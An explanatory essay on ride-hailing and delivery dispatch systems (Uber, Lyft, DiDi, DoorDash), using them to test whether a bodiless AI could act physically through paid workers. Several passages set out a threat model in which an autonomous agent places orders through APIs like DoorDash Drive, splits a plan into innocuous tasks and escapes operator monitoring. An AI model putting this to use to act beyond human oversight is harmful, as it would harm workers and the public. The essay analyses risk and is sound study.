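# Dispatch software in ride-hailing, delivery and warehouses, and whether AI can act physically through people

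## The claim that software cannot act physically, and why dispatch systems bear on it

Ride-hailing companies, food-delivery platforms and large warehouses use software to direct physical work. When a passenger orders a car through Uber, a program rather than an employee picks a nearby driver and sends them the trip, which they have a few seconds to accept. DoorDash sends couriers to restaurants in much the same way, and in Amazon's warehouses a screen or scanner shows workers which item to take from which shelf. These programs are dispatch systems, which decide which worker gets which physical task and when.

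Most research on dispatch systems concerns pay, safety and labour law. But the systems also bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence, because they have no bodies and yet millions of people drive, carry and lift things on their instructions every day. A common reason for not worrying about a hostile or malfunctioning AI is that it would have no body either. On this view, it could write, calculate and perhaps break into other computers, but it could not pick anything up.

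### The claim and a reply to it

Kyle Munkittrick's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, published in Discover Magazine, argues that an AI could not in practice affect the world beyond computers. The singularity is the supposed moment when AI outruns human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Munkittrick was answering a blogger, Michael Anissimov, who had warned that such an AI might strip away the atmosphere in pursuit of its goals. Munkittrick replied that every scenario of this type presumes the AI can act outside computers. He argued that Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, becomes dangerous only because people connect it to nuclear weapons and then build it an army of robots, and that it would have stayed on a closed network. Technology also needs people to keep it running, he wrote, so an AI that launched the missiles would destroy its own power supply. He concluded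 that any such system would need "some helping hands out in the world".

Munkittrick then considered whether an AI could trick people into lending it those hands, and thought it absurd that the scientists who built it would be fooled. Munkittrick argued that even if a few were, they could not give it a factory that could turn raw material into finished products without human help, and concluded that nobody needs to worry until the whole economy runs on robot labour.

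The point about dependence is sound as far as it goes, though how long AI will need people is a separate debate. The argument is weaker on how AI could get physical work done, because Munkittrick considers robots and trickery but leaves out wages. Most people who drive or carry goods for a living do it because it pays. They have not been tricked, they need not share their employer's aims, and they often have only a vague idea of what the work is for.

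In a stronger version of the claim, an app can send a taxi across town, but little follows from that. Its defenders could argue that people take instructions from software only because a company they recognise backs it, pays them and answers to the courts, and that without the company they would stop, or at least start asking questions. They could add that a plan big enough to matter would need so many people, for so long, that some of them would work out what they were part of and refuse.

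Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that AI could act in the physical world without a body. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses what might go wrong with "powerful AI", by which he means systems more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. By his definition, these systems have no body but have every tool available to a person who works remotely, and can use those tools to give directions to humans and order materials, among other things. Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the fear that such systems could seize control, but he offers two answers to it. The systems could commandeer existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the building of robots. They also might not need a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never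 met.

Amodei makes that last observation in one sentence of a long essay and gives no examples. It is plainly true, and it shows that whoever gives an order need not be in the room. But it does not fully establish the conclusion, because the absent party in his sentence is still a person. A courier who has never met the customer still assumes that a customer exists and wants dinner. Whether the courier would carry on without that assumption is an empirical question. Dispatch systems are a good place to look for evidence because they have already removed one person from the chain, the manager who passes on the order.

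### Algorithmic management and the command channel

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term algorithmic management for software that takes on managerial functions, together with the "surrounding institutional devices that support algorithms in practice". These functions include assigning tasks and monitoring, rating, paying and disciplining workers. The researchers interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers, and read 128 posts from drivers' forums and 132 official blog posts from the companies. The sample is too small to show how common any attitude is among drivers, but it was enough to describe how the system worked. Software matched drivers with passengers, showed drivers on a map where fares were rising, and tracked their ratings and the share of trips they accepted. This let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of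 drivers.

None of this requires very intelligent software. In *The New Architecture of Control*, a 2026 article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, Skylar Wu points out that many such systems run on simple if-then rules. If a worker's acceptance rate drops below a set figure, the system shows that worker fewer tasks; if the customer rating drops below another, it suspends the account. Other systems use machine learning to forecast demand or adjust pay, but Wu argues that the difference hardly matters for the control of labour. The same point counts against the claim that software cannot act physically. If a table of thresholds can help to move a fleet of drivers around a city, the power to move them comes from what the software is connected to rather than from its intelligence.

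The route from a software output to a physical act by a person can be called the command channel. It consists of instruction, payment, checking and penalty. A stranger who gets a text asking them to carry a box across town will probably ignore it. An Uber driver responds to a ride request because it comes with a fare, the driver's phone reports whether the car is moving towards the passenger, and a driver who ignores too many requests may lose access to the app. An AI that can write a persuasive message can supply the instruction, but it still needs the payment, checking and penalty.

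Any task sent through a dispatch system has an operator and a requester. The operator is the company that runs the system and is legally responsible for it. The requester is whoever places the order, which may be a customer, a business, a program or an AI agent. On an Uber trip, the passenger is the requester and Uber is the operator. In an Amazon warehouse, a shopper's order starts the work, but Amazon decides how its staff carry it out.

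An autonomous agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. The dispatch systems at Uber or Amazon are not autonomous agents, because the operator sets the objective, such as reducing waiting time or cost, and the system chooses from a short list of actions. An autonomous agent could, however, use somebody else's command channel as a requester, or, at least in principle, try to assemble its own.

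### How many people work this way

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, reported a record 10.2 million drivers and couriers worldwide in the company's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (5 August 2026), and said they earned over $25 billion in the quarter. The 10.2 million appears to be a monthly count, since Uber's *Q4 25 Prepared Remarks* gave the comparable figure for the end of 2025 as 9.7 million "monthly" drivers and couriers. Average earnings were roughly $2,450 per person for the quarter, but this average combines full-time drivers with people who work a few evenings, and covers countries with very different fares. Uber recorded 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026, or about 45 million a day, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing.

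DoorDash's headline number is looser because it counts anyone who delivered at some point in the year. Public First's report on the company's American business puts it at more than 8 million people in the United States in 2025. They earned nearly $20 billion including tips, an average of less than $2,500 each, and worked about four hours a week on average in the fourth quarter. The Santa Monica Daily Press adds that the typical courier was active for roughly 10 weeks of the year. If 10 weeks were also the average, about 1.5 million people would have been delivering in any given week. Even so, DoorDash's *Q4 2025 Earnings Press Release* reports 903 million orders worldwide in three months, close to 10 million a day.

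Amazon's warehouse staff are employees, and the count is firmer. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) gives an average workforce of 819,757 in 2024 across 1,172 warehouse, logistics and delivery sites in the United States. The centre is a union body that campaigns against Amazon's safety record, but it took these numbers from Amazon's submissions to the federal workplace-safety regulator. They exclude the contractors whose drivers deliver many of the parcels. The centre calculates that Amazon employed 39% of all American warehouse workers that year. Amazon reports more than 1.5 million full- and part-time employees worldwide, including office staff.

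The usual figure for platform workers in Europe, 43 million, is a projection. The Council of the EU counted 28.3 million people working through digital labour platforms in 2022 and expected 43 million in 2025. The European Labour Authority describes the 43 million as an estimate. By December 2026, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, were giving it as the current number of people who work through apps, with a link to the Council's page.

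Surveys suggest a number much smaller than 43 million. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that representative surveys consistently put platform work at 2–5% of employment. In a 2022 pilot survey by the EU's statistical office, 3% of people aged 15 to 64 had done platform work in the previous year, which would be roughly 9 million people across the EU. A later survey, from 2024–2025, found 2.7%, so growth since 2022 probably doesn't explain the gap. Both totals also include translators and others who work only at a desk. The 43 million figure is best treated as an upper limit, and probably a high one.

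These counts cover different periods, and they overlap because many drivers keep several apps open, so adding them would be a mistake. Even on cautious readings, though, well over ten million people do physical work that a dispatch system assigns them.

### Three questions inside the claim

"AI cannot act in the physical world" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The daily totals at Uber and DoorDash suggest that software can reliably get people to do short, familiar physical tasks. The totals do not show that any particular worker reliably complies. If one driver lets a request lapse, the system can try another, and the passenger may never know. This reliability comes from having many people within reach, so a requester with only one candidate for a job would not have it.

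Uber's dispatch system serves Uber, under rules that its engineers wrote and can rewrite, so its success is not evidence that an outsider could use its drivers for ends that Uber did not choose. But Uber does not choose the purpose of each trip. It decides that its drivers will carry passengers for money, and the passenger decides where to go and need not explain why. The software handles a trip to a warehouse the same way whatever the passenger means to do there.

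The strong version of the claim is that software cannot act through workers for ends they would reject if they knew them. The number of trips dispatched doesn't test this, because nearly all trips serve purposes that no driver would mind. The evidence has to come from the rare cases in which somebody used workers for a purpose that was hidden from them. It also matters how finely a job can be divided, because someone who would refuse a whole plan may see nothing wrong with a five-minute piece of it.

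Munkittrick could be wrong about reliability and still right about hidden ends. Amodei's sentence, for its part, fits any mixture of answers.

### What to ask of each case

Dispatch systems differ a good deal from one another, and five questions bring out the differences that matter here.

1. Who sets the goal? On most platforms the operator sets the objective and the requester sets the errand. The case closest to what Munkittrick had in mind is one where neither of them is a person.

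2. What can be ordered? Every channel has a menu. A passenger can have an Uber driver go from one address to another but cannot have the same driver change a lock. A short menu rules out most harmful requests, though it does nothing about a harmless-looking request with a harmful purpose.

3. What does the worker know? In the period that Lee and colleagues studied, a driver saw the passenger's name, picture, rating and location, and had 15 seconds to decide. One driver complained that the map was zoomed in so far that it was hard to tell whether the pick-up was somewhere worth going. That is thin information even about the trip, and it contains nothing about the reason for it.

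4. What does refusal cost? It may cost nothing beyond the fare. It may lower the worker's acceptance rate, the share of offered tasks that the worker takes, which some platforms use to grant or withhold benefits. At worst it leads to deactivation, the closing or suspension of the account. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe, because turning them down could hurt their ratings and put their accounts at risk. They do not say how many drivers felt this way, and a risk to oneself is a different thing from harm to a stranger. Still, it is evidence that some people will go through with a task they object to when the channel has a penalty attached.

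5. Who can stop it? A worker can decline a single task. The operator can block a requester, change a rule or switch the system off, provided that somebody notices the problem, which is harder when a handful of managers look after thousands of drivers. An autonomous agent that placed its orders through Uber would be subject to that power. If it ran a channel of its own, the job of stopping it would fall to payment companies, the police and the workers themselves.

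## Uber, Lyft and DiDi: how an algorithm assigns drivers to passengers

Lyft, Uber's main American rival, and DiDi, a Chinese company that also operates in Brazil and elsewhere, have described their dispatch systems in technical papers. Company staff wrote or co-wrote most of these papers and ran the tests in them, so the reported gains deserve some caution. But the papers describe how the software works in detail, and their descriptions largely agree.

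### One ride from request to drop-off

A passenger opens the app, looks at the price and the estimated arrival time, and requests a car. The request joins a pool of nearby requests that have no driver yet. A second pool contains the drivers who are logged in and free. Every few seconds, the software compares the two pools and decides which driver should get which passenger. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) calls this matching step the most important algorithm in Lyft's network, which makes hundreds of millions of matches a year.

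The software then sends an offer to the driver's phone. Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* that a Lyft driver has a fixed period, such as ten or twenty seconds, to accept or decline an offer, and receives no others until they respond or the time runs out. If the driver declines or doesn't respond in time, the request waits for a later round.

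In 2015, Lee and colleagues described ride offers that showed drivers who the passenger was and where to pick them up. Since 2022, Uber and Lyft have also shown many American drivers the expected pay and the destination before they accept, which makes it easier to judge whether a trip is worth taking.

A driver who accepts follows the app's directions to the pick-up point and then to the destination. The driver or passenger can still cancel on the way, and Lyft's software can switch the driver to a different passenger or assign the next passenger before the current one gets out. At drop-off the app charges the passenger and credits the driver, so they don't have to agree a price or handle money.

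### Matching in batches

Sending each passenger the nearest free driver is the obvious way to match, but it can make the total pick-up time longer than necessary. Azagirre and colleagues give an example. At 6 pm Rider 1 requests a car, and Driver A is 3 minutes away and Driver B is 2 minutes away. A minute later Rider 2 requests a car, 10 minutes from Driver A and 5 from Driver B. Under the nearest-first rule Driver B has already gone to Rider 1, so Driver A must go to Rider 2, and the two pick-ups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes in total. If Driver A goes to Rider 1 and Driver B to Rider 2, they take 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

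When drivers are scarce, the nearest-first rule can make the shortage worse. Even the nearest free driver is far away, so each pick-up takes longer and each driver completes fewer trips an hour, which leaves even fewer drivers free. Economists call this a wild goose chase.

Lyft instead gathers all the open requests and free drivers every few seconds and matches them together, which is known as batch matching. For each possible pairing of a rider i with a driver j, the software calculates a weight w(i,j), a number for how good that pairing would be. It sets a(i,j) to 1 for the pairings it makes and to 0 for the others, and chooses them so as to

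maximise Σ w(i,j) × a(i,j)

under the conditions that no rider gets more than one driver and no driver gets more than one rider. This is a maximum-weight matching problem, and mathematicians have had an exact way to solve it, the Hungarian method, since 1955.

Suppose each weight in the example is 15 minus the pick-up time in minutes. The nearest-first pairings have weights of 13 and 5, a total of 18. The other pairings have weights of 12 and 10, a total of 22, so the software chooses them.

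In practice, a batch covers only a few seconds, so Rider 1 and Rider 2, who appear a minute apart, would not be in the same one. To get the 8-minute result, the software would have to keep Rider 1 waiting when it could have sent a car at once, or swap the drivers afterwards. DiDi often keeps riders waiting in this way, which it calls holding. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a passenger may do better to wait a few more rounds for a driver half a mile away than to take one who is three miles away now. However, a passenger with no driver assigned may give up and look for another way to travel.

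Engineers can set the weights to reward short pick-ups, high fares or anything else they can express as a number, without changing how the solver finds the best set of matches. Most improvements to Lyft's matching have therefore been changes to the weights, or to the filters that rule out some pairings before the solver starts.

### Putting a value on where a driver ends up

A weight based on pick-up time doesn't account for whether the driver is likely to find another passenger where the trip ends. Lyft started work on this problem in early 2020, as the pandemic was upsetting the usual balance between drivers and riders. In 2021 it changed its weights using reinforcement learning, in which software uses the results of earlier decisions to improve later ones.

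The method relies on a value function, V(s), which estimates how much a free driver in state s will earn on average over the following hours. The state includes the place, the time and the local balance of drivers and requests. Azagirre and colleagues describe two drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 before stopping and the other earns $150, so the value of being free in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225.

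The software uses these values to score each possible trip:

score = r + (1 − p)(γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

- r is the expected immediate reward, which for a trip is the fare.
- V(s) is the value of being free where the driver is now. The formula subtracts it because a driver who takes this trip gives up the chance of others.
- V(s′) is the value of being free at the destination.
- γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, and d is the length of the trip. Raising γ to the power of d reduces the value of the destination, and reduces it more for a long trip, because the driver will get there later.
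- p is the probability that the driver or the passenger cancels. A cancelled trip does not take the driver to the destination, so the formula multiplies the change in value by 1 − p, the chance that the trip goes ahead.

The score is therefore the fare plus the expected change in the driver's prospects. With some invented numbers, a lower fare can win:

| | Trip to a quiet suburb | Trip to the city centre |
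|---|---|---|
| Expected fare, r | $24 | $16 |
| Value where the driver is now, V(s) | $100 | $100 |
| Value at the destination, V(s′) | $80 | $110 |
| Discount for the length of the trip, γᵈ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chance of cancellation, p | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score | $4.56 | $23.02 |

The suburban trip scores 24 + 0.9 × (0.98 × 80 − 100) = $4.56, and the trip to the centre scores 16 + 0.9 × (0.98 × 110 − 100) = $23.02. If the suburban fare were $15, its score would be negative, and the solver would leave the driver free rather than make the match.

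Lyft drivers receive one offer at a time, so the driver in this example would see the $16 trip but not the $24 one. That would probably be a good outcome for someone who planned to keep working. But V(s) describes an average driver who keeps working, and a driver who meant to go home after this trip would earn $8 less. Lyft's software can therefore raise drivers' earnings overall while giving a particular driver a worse offer, and the driver cannot tell when this happens.

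The values come from live data. After each round of matching, the software adjusts its estimate for the place where a driver started:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

The part in brackets is the difference between what the match appears to be worth, including the driver's prospects at the destination, and the software's previous estimate. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that difference added to the estimate. If α is 0.05 and the driver above takes the trip to the centre, the difference is 16 + 107.80 − 100 = $23.80, and V(s) rises by 5% of that, from $100 to $101.19. For a driver who stays idle, the fare is zero and the estimate falls slightly with every matching cycle. Over time, estimates fall in places where drivers wait around and rise where they quickly find good fares. In Miami, the estimates rose above those of the previous week on New Year's Eve, when demand was high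 and drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels a few days later.

Many combinations of place and time have too few trips for a reliable estimate of their own, so Lyft's engineers calculated V(s) as a weighted sum of simpler factors, such as map squares, periods of the day and vehicle types. They knew that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, was well suited to the task, but they rejected it as not transparent enough for real-time use in such a critical part of the business. They were already asking the company to trust an algorithm that changed itself as it ran, and with a simple sum people could at least see which factors had changed.

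### Testing the change on whole cities

Technology companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which gives a random half of users the new version and the rest the old one. This doesn't work for matching because both halves draw on the same drivers. If the new algorithm left drivers better spread across the city, passengers in the old group would benefit too, and the comparison would miss part of the effect.

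Lyft instead ran a switchback experiment, turning the new algorithm on and off for everyone in a region at the same time. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the design with one-hour blocks, grouped in pairs. In the first week, the algorithm is randomly set to on or off for the first hour of each pair, and the second hour gets the opposite setting. The next week reverses the schedule, so each hour of the week appears once with the algorithm on and once with it off. Each region has its own schedule, and the analysts discard data from just before and after each switch.

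In practice one hour was too short. The software could only move drivers by giving them passengers, so most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours, which allowed fewer comparisons per week. The experiment ran for a month in 2021 across all of Lyft's regions.

The share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. The share that riders cancelled fell by 3%, and the share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. These are relative changes. If one request in twenty had previously gone without a driver, a 13% fall would mean finding drivers for fewer than one more request in a hundred. Even so, Lyft put the gain at millions of additional rides and over $30 million in added revenue a year, although the revenue figure comes from its internal models. It introduced the algorithm everywhere in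 late 2021.

DiDi fully deployed a similar system in a large city outside China in December 2021. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes software that matched drivers every two seconds and updated its values every ten. The weight of each possible match combined the fare with the change in the driver's prospects, subtracted a penalty for drawbacks such as a long pick-up, and multiplied the result by the estimated chance that the trip would be completed. In an earlier two-week test in five cities, which alternated between the new and old methods every three hours, total driver income rose by 1.3% on average, with busier cities counting for more. It rose by 2.0% in one large city and fell by 0.7% in a smaller one. The researchers suspect that planning ahead helps less where drivers and requests are sparse.

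Both systems learned while they ran, but they learned only how to score matches. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that learning controlled only one term of DiDi's calculation, and a conventional solver still matched drivers to passengers.

### What changed by 2026

Lyft still dispatches drivers in rounds of a few seconds. Ekbatani and colleagues describe match scores that depend on factors including the predicted pick-up time, trip length, pay and driver utilisation. They say Lyft's process is broadly similar to Uber's and DiDi's. For Uber, this is second-hand evidence from a paper that a competitor's staff co-wrote, and it gives little detail about how Uber scores a match.

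The main change at Lyft is an ongoing move from exclusive to non-exclusive dispatch. Exclusive dispatch offers a request to one driver at a time, so the passenger waits longer after every refusal. Non-exclusive dispatch sends the request to several drivers at once. In the companion paper *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I*, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) say that ride-hailing platforms increasingly do this because they cannot be sure that a driver will accept.

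If each driver has a 60% chance of accepting a trip and decides independently, offering it to three drivers at once raises the chance that at least one accepts from 60% to about 94% (1 − 0.4³). The software can therefore find a driver more reliably without any individual driver becoming more likely to accept.

If several drivers accept, the software can give the ride to whoever answers first, which is fast but may favour a distant driver with quick reactions, or it can wait for all the answers and pick the best match. The Lyft and Chicago researchers compared these rules in simulations based on Lyft's data. Non-exclusive dispatch found drivers sooner and produced more and better matches than exclusive dispatch. Taking the first answer was fastest, while waiting gave the best individual matches. Holding back some offers also helped, because a driver who is considering one request is unavailable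 for the next. The simulations assume that drivers would accept as often as before, which may be wrong if they tire of accepting rides that then go to someone else.

DiDi has changed the matching itself. In its usual process, one model predicts whether the driver will accept and whether either side will cancel, a hand-written formula turns those predictions into weights, and a solver uses the weights to make the matches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GenMatch* that improving one of these steps doesn't necessarily improve the final set of matches. GenMatch replaces all three steps with one neural network, which selects a driver and a request, removes every other possible match involving either of them, and repeats until none remain. It learned mainly from records of completed trips. Yue and colleagues tried a related approach in DiDi's simulator two years earlier, but GenMatch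 has handled live ride requests.

Unlike software that only learns how to score matches, GenMatch also learns how to make them. In two-week tests in three cities outside China, dispatch switched every hour between GenMatch and DiDi's existing system. With GenMatch, the share of requests that ended in a completed trip was 3.9% higher, driver income was 3.0% higher and the average pick-up time was 1.8% shorter.

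A second DiDi project changed how the software decides when to hold back a possible match. Engineers had written a reward formula by hand to balance completed trips against cancellations, waiting time and the driver's effort. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a reward model trained on what passengers and drivers did. The model compares related cases, such as a request that failed with one driver and later led to a completed trip with another, and learns to give the completed case a higher score. Developers of language models use much the same technique to train their models on people's preferences between answers. On pairs not used in its training, the reward model scored the completed case higher 84.5% of the time.

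DiDi tested ALIGN-HOLD for 28 days in five Brazilian cities, from 31 May to 27 June 2026, on about 100,000 requests a day. Completed trips were 0.57% higher than with the hand-written formula, driver income was 0.64% higher, and cancellations by passengers who already had a driver were 2.1% lower. The system now serves DiDi's Brazilian market. These gains are smaller than GenMatch's, but the two projects had different starting points and were tested separately, so the figures do not show which approach is better.

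### What people still decide

People decided what DiDi's software should learn from, even where it learns its own reward. Zhang and colleagues treated a completed trip as the better outcome in every comparison. They also excluded cases that seemed uninformative about match quality, many of them short trips with short waits that were still not completed. Lyft's engineers chose to maximise drivers' long-run earnings. For DiDi's 2022 system, engineers chose the penalties and used an automated search in a simulator to weight each part of the score.

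People also limit which matches the software can consider. Lyft filters them by ride type and distance. DiDi filters them by rules on pick-up distance, service area and other business matters before the neural network receives the list, and GenMatch has no control over these filters. ALIGN-HOLD can recommend that a match wait, but a separate table converts the recommendation into seconds, up to a fixed maximum.

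DiDi uses the kind of neural network that Lyft once ruled out, but its engineers train the ALIGN-HOLD model offline, away from live traffic, and release it in numbered versions. They monitor completed trips, driver income, cancellations and the share of matches on hold, and can return to an earlier version if an alarm goes off. If GenMatch's answer arrives late or in the wrong form, the old dispatch engine takes over automatically. The operator can therefore reverse a bad change quickly, as long as the problem shows up in the figures it monitors. Those figures would not reveal a harmful purpose behind a trip that runs smoothly, because the passenger still gets a ride and the driver still gets paid.

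All of these systems are also limited to pairing a driver with an existing request or delaying the pairing. They cannot create trips, so they have a great deal of influence over which driver goes where but almost none over why anyone is travelling. Azagirre and colleagues ran into this limit at Lyft. Their software might calculate that drivers would be valuable in downtown New York, but it could send them there only with passengers who already wanted to go.

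The matching models use inputs such as location, time, fare, pick-up distance and the chance of a cancellation. None of the papers lists the reason for a trip as an input. Lyft has other software to detect fraud and improve safety, which may stop some requests or accounts.

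## DoorDash: orders placed by programs, and the couriers sent to close Waymo's doors

A ride-hailing passenger is usually ready to leave when the car arrives, but a restaurant meal may still be cooking, so DoorDash's dispatch system has to predict when food will be ready as well as how long a journey will take. It can also give one courier several orders at once. Another company's software can place orders with DoorDash without anyone typing them in. In early 2026 DoorDash was also sending couriers to close the doors of Waymo's driverless taxis.

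### How DoorDash assigns a delivery

DoorDash calls its couriers Dashers and its dispatch system DeepRed. *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021), a post on the company's engineering blog, describes an order's path through the system.

The software first lists the couriers who could take the order, either because they are free and close to the restaurant or because they are about to finish a delivery nearby. It also looks for other orders that one courier could carry on the same trip, perhaps because they come from the same block or are going to neighbouring addresses. Each combination of a courier with one or more orders is a possible offer.

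Machine-learning models then predict how each possible offer would turn out. One estimates when the food will be ready. Others estimate how long each part of the courier's journey will take, including parking, collecting the order and returning to the vehicle. Some estimates are simple. For parking at a given store, for example, DoorDash can use the average time couriers needed there over the past month. Another model estimates how likely the courier is to accept. Rain lowers that likelihood in places where many couriers ride motorbikes.

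Finally, the software scores the possible offers and chooses the best set for the whole area. The score balances efficient use of couriers' time against fast delivery, with a penalty for complicated routes, where small prediction errors add up. Like Lyft's batch matching, this considers many orders and couriers together, but Lyft's method pairs one driver with one rider, which doesn't suit a courier carrying three meals. DoorDash engineers explain in an older post that they replaced the Hungarian method with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some answers must be whole numbers, such as 1 to send an offer and 0 to leave it out. This let them plan routes with several deliveries, and commercial solvers were up to ten times faster.

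Like DiDi's software, DeepRed can hold a request until someone better placed is free. Meal preparation time is another reason to wait. If a meal needs another 15 minutes and the nearest free courier is 4 minutes away, offering the order immediately could leave the courier waiting at the restaurant for 11 minutes.

When the time comes, the software sends the offer to the chosen courier. If they decline, it keeps looking for someone else until a courier picks up the order. DoorDash's engineers often call this process "assignment", but Feng, Liao and Xie (2026) call the word a misnomer in a footnote to *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization*, because Dashers are free to decline any offer.

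### Paying more couriers to turn out

DoorDash can also draw couriers to an area at a busy time by offering extra money, known as peak pay. It publishes some of these offers in advance so that couriers can plan around them.

Peak pay costs money, while grouping orders saves it but makes some customers wait longer. DoorDash used to set the two separately, and the results could be wasteful. On a Friday evening in downtown San Francisco, one system might group many orders to save money while another paid for extra couriers to make up for the delays, at a higher cost than the grouping had saved. The method that Feng and colleagues describe sets both together. It chooses a level of peak pay and a level of grouping for each area and period so as to

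minimise Σ w(s,t) × D(s,t,i,j) × x(s,t,i,j)

while keeping Σ C(s,t,i,j) × x(s,t,i,j) ≤ B.

- s is the area and t the period.
- i is the level of peak pay and j the level of grouping.
- x is 1 for the combination that the software chooses and 0 for the rest, with exactly one choice for each area and period.
- w is the volume of deliveries, so busier areas and periods count for more.
- D is the predicted average delivery time and C the predicted total cost.
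- B is the overall budget.

With some invented numbers for one area in one hour, the options might look like this:

| Peak pay per delivery | Share of orders grouped | Average delivery time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36 minutes | $5,000 |
| None | 30% | 40 minutes | $4,600 |
| $2 | 10% | 31 minutes | $5,700 |
| $2 | 30% | 34 minutes | $5,250 |

With a budget of $5,300, the best choice is to pay the extra $2 and group 30% of orders. The real budget covers nearly half a million combinations of area and period, so the software can spend more where it saves the most time.

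All of this depends on knowing how couriers respond to pay, and ordinary records are misleading because DoorDash adds peak pay when couriers are scarce and deliveries are slow. A model trained on those records could predict that raising pay would slow deliveries. The engineers therefore ran an experiment on a small share of couriers, raising peak pay by $1 for some and lowering it by $1 for others so that the cuts would fund the increases. They tested different levels of grouping with a switchback experiment like Lyft's. Feng and colleagues report that the combined system improved delivery quality and reduced total cost in several tests, but they don't give the size of either effect.

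People at DoorDash still chose to minimise delivery time, which they treat as a guide to how much customers will order in future. They also set rules for individual stores and businesses, which DeepRed reads before it makes an offer. Gupta and Arwood (2024) explain in *Meeting DoorDash Growth with a Self-Service Logistics Configuration Platform* that incorrect settings had caused several outages. DoorDash's newer platform holds each change for approval by default, but automatically approves some routine ones, such as changes to a store's capacity.

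### How a program orders a courier

DoorDash Drive lets a restaurant or shop use DoorDash's couriers to deliver orders placed on its own website. Staff can fill in a form for each delivery, or the business can connect its software to the Drive API so that the software requests deliveries automatically.

The program first requests a quote. If DoorDash can make the delivery, it replies with a price, and the program has five minutes to accept, according to DoorDash's *Retail Onboarding Kit*. Accepting creates the delivery, and DeepRed can start searching for a courier. The code is short. A sample program in DoorDash's *get started* guide sends two addresses, a phone number, some instructions and an order value.

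DoorDash's *Drive API (2.1.2)* reference lists the fields that a request can contain, and DoorDash's *Integration requirements* set out which of them a business needs for live deliveries. The main ones are:

| Part of the request | What the program sends | Needed for live deliveries? |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | Where to collect the order and where to take it | Yes |
| Contacts | The customer's first name and phone number, and the store's phone number | Yes, unless the store's details are already on file |
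| Contents | Each item's name, quantity, size, weight and price, with yes-or-no flags for alcohol, tobacco, hemp and medicines | Recommended, but compulsory for restricted goods |
| Value | The subtotal in cents, so 1999 means $19.99 | Recommended, to help with refunds |
| Instructions | Free text for the courier, such as a gate code | Recommended |
| Tip | An amount in cents | Recommended, because it can help to find a courier sooner |
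| Proof of delivery | A photo, signature, PIN or identity check | Depends on the order |

Besides having a courier carry a bag from one address to another, a program can have them shop for the items, set up a catering order, or bring back a cheque or a pizza bag. The request has no field for the purpose of the delivery, and for ordinary goods the program can leave out the list of contents. The program can somewhat influence how quickly a courier accepts by setting the tip, much as DoorDash does with peak pay.

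The program can also check on the work it orders. DoorDash's replies have fields for the courier's name, phone number, vehicle and location. For a contactless delivery, the app automatically asks the courier for a photo, but the courier can skip it by reporting that they handed the order to the customer, according to DoorDash's *CnG Drive Onboarding Kit*.

Uber Direct, Uber's equivalent, works much the same way. Uber says the merchant's software requests a quote, then sends the delivery details once the customer has confirmed. Uber then sends the job to a courier, who accepts it in the same app that drivers use, and the merchant's software receives updates. Docs.rs' *Function uber_api::create_delivery*, which documents a software library for Uber's API, lists similar fields, including the value of the goods and instructions of up to 280 characters. Uber says a merchant can also require the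 courier to collect a signature or scan a barcode.

Neither system requires anyone at the merchant to approve each request. If an AI agent controlled a restaurant's ordering software, its requests could look the same as those from the restaurant's normal checkout page. Either way, the courier would see an address, a fee and perhaps a gate code.

### The accounts, contracts and rules behind a request

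Getting access to these systems is harder than writing the code. Uber Direct requires a customer account and an access token, a string of characters that identifies the business to Uber's computers. DoorDash currently restricts live access to the Drive API and advises developers who haven't finished their software to pause work. Its staff review every finished product, and the developer must demonstrate a test delivery to them live. DoorDash can still disable the developer's credentials after approval if the business or its software breaks the rules.

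DoorDash's (2025) US terms for Drive define merchants as restaurants, grocery stores and other businesses that sell products to consumers. DoorDash invoices merchants monthly, with payment due in 15 days. A merchant that allows couriers to leave orders unattended accepts DoorDash's record of a completed delivery as conclusive proof that it took place. Under the contract, a software record can therefore settle whether a person carried out a physical task.

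A software company can also connect many merchants to DoorDash. DoorDash's *Technology License and Terms of Use for Middleware Providers* (2024) require such a company to guarantee that the information it sends is true and to carry insurance, including at least $1 million of general liability cover and $2 million for technology and cyber risks. DoorDash can suspend the company's access immediately, completely or for particular merchants.

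The rules on what couriers may carry prohibit many of the most obviously dangerous errands. DoorDash bans weapons, explosives, illegal drugs, stolen goods, money and most hazardous materials, among other things. Alcohol, tobacco, prescription medicines, gift cards and any single item over 60 pounds need its written approval. Uber has published a similar list that includes firearms, explosives and stolen property.

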